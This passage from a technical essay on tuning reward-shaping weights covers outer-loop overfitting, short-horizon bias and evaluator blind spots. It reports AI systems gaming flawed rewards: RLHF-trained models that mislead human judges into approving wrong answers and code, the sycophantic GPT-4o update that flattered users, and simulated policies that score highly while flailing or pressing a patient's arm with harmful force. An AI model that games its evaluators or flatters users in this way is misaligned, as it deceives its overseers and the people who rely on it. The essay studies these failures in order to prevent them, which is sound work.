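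They trained agents with each of these using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action, and varied the discount factor and learning rate. They also compared Q-learning with three deep-learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN, on 107 expert-written reward functions. Every score was an average of ten runs.

To compare two settings, they ranked the reward functions in each and calculated Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that have the same order in both settings minus the share that have opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

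| Settings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
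| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A τ of 0.07 means that the two settings agree on about 54% of pairs, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. For some reward functions, the difference between settings was very large. In 1,000 further runs, the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] led to about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. Another, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated that comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The first result had exaggerated a real gap, as the optimiser's curse would predict for an example picked because it was extreme.

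The low correlations probably overstate the practical problem. They cover all the reward functions, including many poor ones whose order doesn't matter to someone looking for the best, and noise in the scores lowers them further. The discount factor also affects which policy is optimal. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, 11% with 0.8 and 0.1% with 0.5. Still, the best reward function in one setting significantly outperformed the top ones from another in 16 of 18 tests. Among the algorithms, PPO and A2C were an exception because the plain task reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 for both.

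Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found similar effects in language models and gave one reason for them: a model learns slowly if its likely answers all get nearly the same reward. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the reward over the model's own answers. If a coding assistant passes a test half the time, the variance is 0.25. If it passes 1% of the time, the variance is about 0.01, and the minimum time is about three times as long, other things being equal. The best weight on that test may therefore differ between a strong assistant and a weak one. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model varied between language models.

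### Thirty experts tune a reward

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and hyperparameters for Hungry Thirsty. All came from US research universities, and more than half were doctoral students. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions. Almost all (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone.

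Booth and colleagues first checked whether each expert's final reward function encoded the task, meaning that its optimal policy performed as well as the optimal policy for the task reward. 83% passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had written a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

One expert, working on a four-by-four grid, submitted the reward values [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. Food and water were 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. With a 0.1 chance of thirst at each step, an agent walking from the water to the food arrived without becoming thirsty, and so could still eat, 73% of the time in the easiest layout and 39% in the hardest. In the hardest layout, the optimal policy for this reward was to stay at the water and collect 0.5 per step while remaining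 hungry. Most participants (83%) chose their values by ranking how good each state seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

The second check was for overfitting to an algorithm or its hyperparameters. It covered the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward function beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger under at least one algorithm. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) met this criterion. One participant had dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

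The 68% figure is less reliable than the 53%. Over 5,000 episodes, a margin of 20,000 is only four steps per 200-step episode, and every participant had several chances to exceed it by luck. The check also left out the participant's own algorithm, so it can't show that the final choice did better with that algorithm, which the definition of overfitting requires.

### From manual to automatic tuning

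An outer loop also selects rewards by how well one learner does with them, so it can overfit in the same way. It may overfit more, since it can try thousands of settings instead of four. But it would avoid some of the experts' mistakes. An agent that drinks forever gets a true reward of almost zero, so an outer loop would not select the weights that caused this behavior, as long as it tested the layouts where it occurs.

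Overfitting to a learner matters only if someone reuses the shaping weights with a different learner. If the designer tunes the weights and releases the assistant that the same process produces, she wants weights that suit that assistant, even if they suit no other. She has a problem if she tunes with a small model and then trains a large one, or keeps the old weights after changing the algorithm. Overfitting to an environment does harm whether or not she reuses the weights, because the finished assistant will work on projects that the outer loop never saw.

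*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats trial-and-error reward design as a warning sign. It recommends that designers use an agent's behaviour only to improve how the reward measures outcomes, or to tune a separately defined shaping reward. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a hyperparameter that helps the algorithm learn. Learned shaping weights fit this advice well, because the true reward stays fixed while the weights change.

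### Short-horizon bias

BiPaRS and similar methods estimate how a weight affects the policy over one or a few updates. This favours weights that improve the policy quickly, even if others would produce a better policy by the end of training. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) first described this effect in the tuning of learning rates.

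With noisy training data, lowering the learning rate steadies the model and immediately reduces its error, but it also slows progress towards a better solution. In a simulated problem with 1,000 parameters, Wu and colleagues compared a schedule that minimised the error one step ahead with one that minimised it at step 250. By step 250, the one-step schedule had an error of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best constant settings and the 4.25 from the longer-horizon schedule. They also tuned the learning rate of a small network for classifying handwritten digits. Its training error at step 20,000 was more than a thousand times higher when they tuned for the error 100 steps ahead than when they tuned for the error 20,000 steps ahead.

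The bias disappeared when the problem had no noise, or when the error was equally sensitive to all parameters. It therefore requires a conflict between early and late progress, which reward weights can create in other ways. Suppose the coding assistant can learn to write tidier code, or to debug. Debugging takes two skills, writing a test that reproduces the bug and using the result, and neither helps without the other. Let the weight on tests be z, between 0 and 1, and the weight on style 1 − z. Each update raises tidiness by 0.1(1 − z) and each debugging skill by 0.1z. True value is tidiness plus the product of the two skills, and all three start at zero. After K updates it is

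V = 0.1K(1 − z) + (0.1Kz)².

| Updates | True value with all weight on style | True value with all weight on tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 9 |

If z starts at 0.5, the derivative of V with respect to z is −0.09 after one update, 0 after ten and +6 after thirty. An outer loop that optimizes V after one update therefore lowers the weight on tests, though raising it would be much better in the long run.

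Further training doesn't correct the mistake. If the outer loop adjusts z after every update with a learning rate of 1, z reaches zero after seven updates. Each debugging skill is then about 0.18, but the one-step derivative is positive only when the skills exceed 0.5. The assistant therefore never learns to debug, even though every true reward was exact.

Razin and colleagues observed a similar reversal in a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They used a high-quality reward model as the true reward and trained the language model on either that reward or a proxy. In the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. An outer loop that used only early results would have given that proxy too much weight.

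### Looking further ahead

A meta-gradient computed through more updates has less short-horizon bias but more noise, because it depends on a longer chain of random updates. *One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, 2021) measured this trade-off in the game Snake, using an outer loop that tuned the discount factor and three other training settings.

| Updates the meta-gradient looked through | Final score | Noise, relative to one update |
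|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| A mixture of 1, 2 and 3 | 115 | 1.7 |

These are averages of only three runs, and the scores for one update varied widely. But in a simpler task, Bonnet and colleagues averaged 256 meta-gradients at every step to remove most of the noise, and looking further ahead then led to faster learning. This suggests that noise caused the decline beyond three updates in Snake. Averaging alone would take about 21 times as many samples to reduce the noise at three updates to the level at one. The mixture removes most of that extra noise by giving the shortest horizon the most weight.

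The noise in Snake came from the agent's random behaviour, because the game counted the score exactly. The coding assistant's designer would also have to deal with noise from the engineer. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that noise in the inner updates can bias the meta-gradient, so averaging more outer samples doesn't remove all of the error.

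*An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of updates largely determined which local optimum the outer loop reached. It also examined a second source of bias, which is that most methods ignore how a change in the weights changes the policy and therefore the data it collects for its next update. In a grid world, correcting for this seemed to help over short horizons but made learning very slow over long ones. Evolution strategies, which compare the results of randomly altered settings and need no derivatives, learned quickly but then moved away from the good solution they had found. All the methods had serious drawbacks, although the experiments were small.

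Some newer methods reduce the computation needed for long horizons. The exact derivative through K updates contains a product of K factors, each of which is 1 minus a term with second derivatives. Ordinary truncation keeps only the last L factors. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) keeps all K factors, expands the product, and drops the combinations that multiply more than L second-derivative terms together. If each of these terms is at most 0.1 in size, with K = 10 and L = 5, the upper bound on the error is 0.0002 times the size of the final gradient, compared with 0.98 times for ordinary truncation. In *DRILL* (2026), which trains simulators according to how much they improve a policy, each further step of the calculation multiplied the truncation error by about 0.64 in a grid world and 0.73 on ten simulated robot tasks.

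Both papers measure the error against the exact gradient for a chosen number of inner updates, so they miss the bias that comes from choosing too small a number. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes drawing the number at random for each run, or starting small and increasing it. Very long horizons early on can make training unstable. A designer with enough compute can avoid the bias altogether by judging only fully trained policies, as DERL does.

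### Validation in other environments

Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used an outer loop to reduce overfitting to one environment. Their method, GERS, works as follows:

1. An agent trains for 30 million steps on the ordinary reward in one simulated environment.
2. An evolutionary search proposes 60 settings of the shaping weights. Each setting adds a weighted sum of the agent's state and action variables to the ordinary reward.
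3. For each setting, a copy of the agent trains for another 81,920 steps in the same environment.
4. Every copy runs in 25 validation environments with different masses and either different friction or different gravity. The search sees only the average ordinary reward.
5. The search shifts towards the settings that scored best, and the best copy becomes the starting point for the next of up to 100 rounds.

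Usaratniwart and colleagues then tested the final agents in 100 new environments drawn from the same range. They compared GERS with ordinary training in one environment and with domain randomisation, which trains directly in the original environment and all 25 validation environments. The table shows averages of five runs.

| Task | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
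| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS beat ordinary training on every task, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. We can conclude little from this, because no difference could have been significant with only five runs on each side. The lowest p-value the test can produce with that many runs is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. GERS reached that lowest value on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, which means all five of its runs beat all five ordinary ones.

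It is less clear that the shaping weights caused the improvement. A full search trains for about 490 million steps in total, 16 times as many as the ordinary agent, and repeatedly keeps the best of 60 copies. Selecting copies this way might help even if the reward never changed, and Usaratniwart and colleagues say they did not separate the effect of selection from that of the shaping weights.

Test scores rose along with validation scores, so the search did not noticeably overfit the 25 environments. However, the search could use up to 600,000 validation episodes, each with an exact reward. Performance also fell sharply when both physical properties went far beyond the validation range.

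Short inner training was a problem here too, because after 81,920 steps many copies had not learned enough for the search to judge their weights. The search therefore ranked some settings wrongly and did not converge. Longer training would have improved the rankings but risked overfitting the agent to its one training environment. The final weights were also used only in the last round of training, so they may not work for an agent that starts from scratch.

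The coding assistant's designer could apply the same idea by choosing weights based on software projects the assistant doesn't train on. Her fifty verdicts would estimate the overall acceptance rate more precisely if she spread them across several projects. If acceptance averages 60% and varies between projects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, fifty verdicts from one project give a standard error of about 12 points. Ten verdicts from each of five projects reduce this to about 8 points.

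### Tuning for several learners, and retuning

A designer who wants reusable weights can average the outer objective over several learners, such as the four combinations of two base models and two algorithms. This remedy follows from the definition of overfitting that Booth and colleagues use, but they didn't test it. With four learners, each setting of the weights requires four training runs, and the result will probably be slightly worse for each learner than weights tuned for that learner alone.

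If she needs only one good assistant, she can tune the weights and the hyperparameters together. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* that the best values of each often depend on the other. They tested joint tuning on a simulated lunar lander, two walking robots and a robot arm that wipes a table. It significantly improved on the baseline in two of the four environments and was competitive in the other two, with little extra computation. They also tried tuning for the average task score minus its standard deviation, which produced much more consistent policies with similar or better average scores.

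Their search saved time by training most settings for only a ninth or a third of the full length and continuing with the most promising. This can discard weights whose benefits appear late, which is another case of short-horizon bias.

Joint tuning makes the weights more specific to one learner, so the designer should check them whenever she changes the base model or the algorithm. She can do this with two training runs of the new model, one using the old weights and one using simple default weights. To compare the results, the engineer would have to judge new patches from both versions.

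## Weights that exploit the evaluator's errors

Collecting many fresh verdicts with the right model after full training would remove most of the noise and most of the mismatch between tuning and use, but it would not remove evaluator error. If the engineer consistently overrates some kind of patch, the outer loop can raise her acceptance rate by choosing weights that train the model to produce more patches of that kind.

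### How the outer loop finds a blind spot

Suppose, as before, that the engineer reads tidy code less carefully. With the designer's current weights, 70% of patches are sound and 30% contain a security hole. The engineer accepts every sound patch and misses 20% of the holes, so her acceptance rate is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76. A higher weight on style produces tidier code that is slightly less secure. Now only 65% of patches are sound, but she misses half of the holes, so her acceptance rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.825. The share of sound patches has fallen by 5 percentage points, but her acceptance rate has risen by 6.5, so the outer loop raises the weight on style.

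Collecting more verdicts makes the worse policy more likely to win. With 50 verdicts on each policy, the better one still wins about one time in five because of noise. With 500 verdicts on each, it wins less than 1% of the time.

The weights can exploit the engineer's errors without anyone intending it. She judges honestly, the assistant doesn't need to know what she overlooks, and the outer loop only compares acceptance rates.

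*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses mathematically how language models learn to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. It considers the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. This policy multiplies the original probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the results to sum to one. When β is small, the share of answers with a given trait changes by about β · Cov(trait, reward), where the covariance is over the original model's answers. Training therefore makes a trait more common if answers with that trait tend to get higher rewards, for whatever reason.

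The same calculation shows how an outer loop treats a shaping weight. Let z be the weight on a proxy f, and let a(y) be the probability that the engineer accepts patch y. As with whole policies, a(y) is the sum of the patch's true value v(y) and her error b(y). For a policy of this form, the derivative of the acceptance rate with respect to z is

β · Cov(a, f) = β · Cov(v, f) + β · Cov(b, f),

where the covariances are over the current policy's patches. The outer loop raises z whenever the total is positive. This can happen when the proxy goes along with lower true value, provided the engineer overrates high-scoring patches strongly enough. Extra verdicts give a better estimate of the left-hand side, but they can't separate the two terms on the right.

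The formula also limits the objection, because when the weights change only slightly, an evaluator error does harm only if it correlates with something the proxies reward.

Hiring more engineers may not help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. Averaging removes random differences between raters, but not a persistent shift that they share. Raters with the same bias also agree with one another, so a quality check based on agreement would miss the problem. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

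### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can increase real people's approval of a model's work without improving the work. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and one to solve programming problems. Because human judgments were too expensive to use in training, the models trained on automated substitutes. The question-answering model's rewards came from reward models fitted to human judgments. The programming model received a reward of 1 if its code passed the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

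35 hired readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
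| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not making less effort. That model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues used the same training method but rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

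These models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had limited time. More importantly, the policies trained directly on a reward that imitated human approval, whereas the coding assistant trains only on tests and style. The experiment shows that optimisation can find errors that human evaluators miss, but learning a few shaping weights would probably do less damage.

Newer work confirms that flawed rewards of this kind are common. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then applied best-of-n sampling to a model's ordinary answers. Stronger selection made the model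 agree with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and correct it more often on the rest.

Whether optimisation helped or did harm thus depended on whether the reward was right. The size of the effect also depends on the starting point. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and agreement adds 0.5 to the reward. Under the formula above, the share that agree rises to 62% with β = 1 and 88% with β = 4. If only 1% agree at the start, the share reaches 7% with β = 4.

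The theory assumes unlimited preference data, so collecting more labels would not remove the bias it describes. The bias can arise even if raters don't favour agreement in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones in either direction.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes.

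OpenAI trained its models on several reward signals at once, and it acknowledges that the signals' relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

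Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

- Offline tests of the model's behaviour and abilities generally looked good, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

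The A/B test could not have been an independent check on the new reward, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward came from the same kind of rating. If users tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, both the reward and the test share that bias, and a larger test would only have made the favourable result look more certain. The expert testers could notice the problem because they judged by a different standard.

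People, not a meta-gradient, set this balance of rewards, so the case is not direct evidence about learned shaping weights. But if an outer loop had set the balance to maximise the A/B result, that result would also have favoured keeping the new reward. The expert testers' judgments would have had no effect unless the designer had included them in the outer objective.

The account is limited as evidence because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no experiment that separated their effects. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum thread, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That problem resembles short-horizon bias, but training for longer would not fix it, because users rated each answer before they could know how it would affect them.

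OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and would block launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B tests looked good.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* come closer to an outer loop. In each, a language model writes a reward function as a short program, policies train on it, and the language model revises the program based on the results. Most of these programs were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tuned the coefficients, so after the first round the systems did much the same thing as BiPaRS, but without a meta-gradient. Most searches trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds.

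Many of the methods treated the simulator's hand-written reward, which the study calls the reference reward, as the true reward and used it to choose between candidate rewards. The reference reward had serious flaws. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies, including 67 of simulated humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of these 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the flaw was in the reward.

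In another task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward that models patients' preferences.

The raters also judged how fully each policy had completed its task. The next table compares these ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order.

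| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arms handling objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robots that help patients) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the reference reward gave credit for upright forward movement that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling. On Assistax, the raters probably overrated the policies. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the target. A designer who saw only the low correlation wouldn't know whether to correct the score or the evaluator.

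The study was small, and both raters were authors who knew its purpose, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. On the 24 clips that both rated, they agreed fairly well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). The researchers picked clips to cover a range of scores, so nine out of 67 isn't an estimate of how often these methods produce bad behaviour. They also didn't measure whether naturalness fell from one round to the next. The study shows that high scores and bad behaviour can occur together, but not that tuning the coefficients made the behaviour worse.

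*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also contains evidence against the objection. One of its new methods, ERA-U, used a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text) to rate frames from each policy's behaviour. It never used the benchmark score during a search, yet it scored higher on the benchmark than most of the methods that used the reference reward or the benchmark's own success signal. An imperfect evaluator can therefore be good enough to choose useful rewards.

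Some of ERA-U's advantage came from other improvements to the search. ERA-S, which differed from ERA-U only in ranking candidates by the reference reward, came first overall. So the better signal helped, but it mattered less than the rest of the design. The researchers also used benchmark scores on four of the 21 tasks to develop ERA-U, although the ranking held without those four.

The vision-language judge was least accurate on the best policies. Its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average for high-scoring policies, nearly twice as much as for weaker ones. Human ratings differed from it by about 0.23 at every level of policy performance. The judge's errors are a problem for an outer loop, which has to distinguish between good policies once it has discarded the bad ones.

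The researchers tested 30 changes to the search methods, and only four clearly helped, including choosing rewards by actual task success. Collecting repeated ratings from the vision-language judge did not clearly help, as one would expect if many of its errors are systematic.

### A low average error can still mislead

A designer might check the engineer's judgement before relying on it. Suppose specialists re-examine 50 of the assistant's current patches and find that she judged 49 correctly. Letting the outer loop maximise her acceptance rate then seems safe.

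Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a check of this kind offers less protection than it appears to. A learned reward model's expected error is the average difference between its rewards and the true ones over a given distribution of data. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy. A sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which the regret can still be large.

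A simple example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about every kind of patch except one, which it overrates by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that kind makes up one in a thousand patches in the test data, the expected error is 0.001, but a policy trained on this reward may learn to write almost nothing but these bad patches. Now suppose every kind of patch makes up at least 1% of the data. With the same expected error of 0.001, the model can't be wrong about any kind by more than 0.1. By the earlier bound of twice the largest error, the regret is at most 0.2.

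How low the error must be therefore depends on how well the test data cover the patches a policy might come to write. Fluri and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to the shift in data that optimisation causes. They found similar problems when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, as is common in training language models.

The theorem applies directly if the designer trains a model to imitate the engineer's verdicts and optimises a policy against that model. The same reasoning applies to the engineer herself. Her record of 49 out of 50 is for patches that the current weights produce, and the outer loop will search for weights that produce different patches.

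### Giving the evaluator better evidence

Many evaluator errors come from missing information. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving automated judges the measurements that a task depends on, such as speed for a running robot. A contact force reading would have revealed that the robot was pressing on the patient's arm, whatever the camera showed. For the coding assistant, the engineer could see security scanner results next to each patch.

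With better evidence, the engineer can still overlook many security holes and rank the two policies correctly, as long as tidiness no longer affects the share she overlooks. In the example with tidy code, suppose that with the scanner she misses the same share m of holes under both settings of the weights. Her acceptance rate is then 0.70 + 0.30m with the old weights and 0.65 + 0.35m with the higher weight on style. The old weights score higher for any m below 1.

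This reply is strong when the designer knows what the evaluator can't see, but sometimes nobody knows. In the robot study, the vision-language judge scored clips in which the camera view hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators could run the programs and write their own tests, but they still approved nearly half of the wrong programs after training.

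### Evaluators with different errors

A second evaluator with different blind spots can catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose a security specialist also reviews each patch and misses 10% of holes, regardless of how tidy the code is, and a patch is accepted only if both reviewers approve it. If their mistakes are independent, the acceptance rate is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.706 with the old weights and 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.668 with the higher weight on style, so the outer loop now correctly chooses the old weights. But if the specialist misses exactly the holes that the engineer misses, the second review changes neither score.

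Agreement between evaluators doesn't reliably show which case applies. The two raters in the robot study agreed closely about completion, but on the patient-care tasks their ratings poorly matched the simulator's records. It is better to choose evaluators who differ in what they know and how they work.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on people's ratings of answers to their own questions makes models more sycophantic than training on ratings from independent labellers. People who rate answers to their own questions may reward an answer for repeating what they already believe. The researchers did not test this conjecture. For the coding assistant, the equivalent would be having patches reviewed by someone other than the person who requested them.

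*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for combining several learned reward models. If the models differ only by chance, for example because each started training from different random numbers, disagreement between them can indicate noise. But models that all learned from the same engineer's verdicts can all reproduce her errors, so an ensemble protects better against overfitting than against errors the models share.

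### Capping the proxies

A designer can also stop maximising the proxies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists reshaping the reward, bounding it and stopping training early among its remedies.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) gave each proxy a target level in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two proxies. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic text measures stood in for human judgment. As training raised either proxy, this average rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point.

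Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each proxy at its proxy point. It solves

maximise over π, minimise over μ: v₀ + Σᵢ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ),

where v₀ measures closeness to the original model, vᵢ is the policy's expected score on proxy i, θᵢ is the target, and μᵢ is the weight on that proxy. Training raises μᵢ while the proxy is below its target and lowers it once the proxy goes above. If style has a target of 0.80 and currently scores 0.90, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers its weight by 0.05. The weight can become negative, and the policy then loses reward for making its code any tidier.

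These learned shaping weights respond to the distance from a target, not to the evaluator's score. This method and a close variant did better than ordinary training with fixed weights, which the researchers had selected from ten preliminary runs. The method was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Targets that allowed for the correlation between the two proxies worked better than targets found for each proxy separately.

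However, finding the targets still requires the true reward, so the evaluator's errors can affect them. Let x be the style score and suppose the true value is x − x², which peaks at x = 0.5. If the engineer overrates tidy code by 0.4x, her score is 1.4x − x², which peaks at x = 0.7. A cap at 0.7 gives a true value of 0.21, compared with the best possible 0.25. That is much better than maximising style, which gives zero at x = 1. But an outer loop that adjusted the weight on style by her verdicts would also settle at 0.7, so the cap gives no extra protection against her errors.

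The designer gets that protection only if she chooses the cap without relying on the same evaluator. She could set it at the typical style score of code her colleagues have maintained successfully for years. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which adapts the method to a single reward model, repeats the search for the proxy point and keeps the most conservative result. This helps if the estimates vary by chance, but repeated searches with one biased evaluator will all tend to set the cap too high.

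A designer who already knows about a particular error can limit the behaviour directly. Shapira and colleagues propose that training should not make a model agree with users' mistakes more often than the original model did. They proved that the smallest change to the policy that achieves this subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each agreeing answer:

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this number is negative. Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the earlier example, where agreement added 0.5 to the reward, λ is 0.5 and cancels the bias exactly.

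This penalty is a negative shaping weight on agreement. The raters prefer agreement, so an outer loop that maximised their approval would be unlikely to learn this weight, and the designer has to impose it. She also needs a program that detects agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Their analysis of the penalty is purely theoretical, though they cite earlier experiments in which similar penalties reduced sycophancy.

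### Treating a reward as evidence of intent

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should not take its reward function literally. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what she wants in those situations and weak evidence elsewhere. Let w̃ be the weights she chose and w* the weights that describe what she really wants. The method assumes that

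P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · U),

where U is the expected true value, according to w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The constant β now expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*.

In the paper's main example, a designer trains a robot on maps with dirt, grass and a target, and never thinks about lava. Every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour on these maps, so her choice of weight is no evidence of whether she minds lava. When lava appears on a new map, a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. The proposed robot samples several possible values of w* and plans for the worst of them at each step, so it goes around. In simulations, this greatly reduced how often the robot entered lava. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, though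 less well when it had to rely on a classifier that had never seen lava.

The same reading could apply to learned shaping weights. If the coding assistant's designer tuned them on projects that never handled passwords, high acceptance rates there are weak evidence of how she wants password code to look. An assistant that took this into account would be cautious with such code even if a particular patch earned a higher reward.

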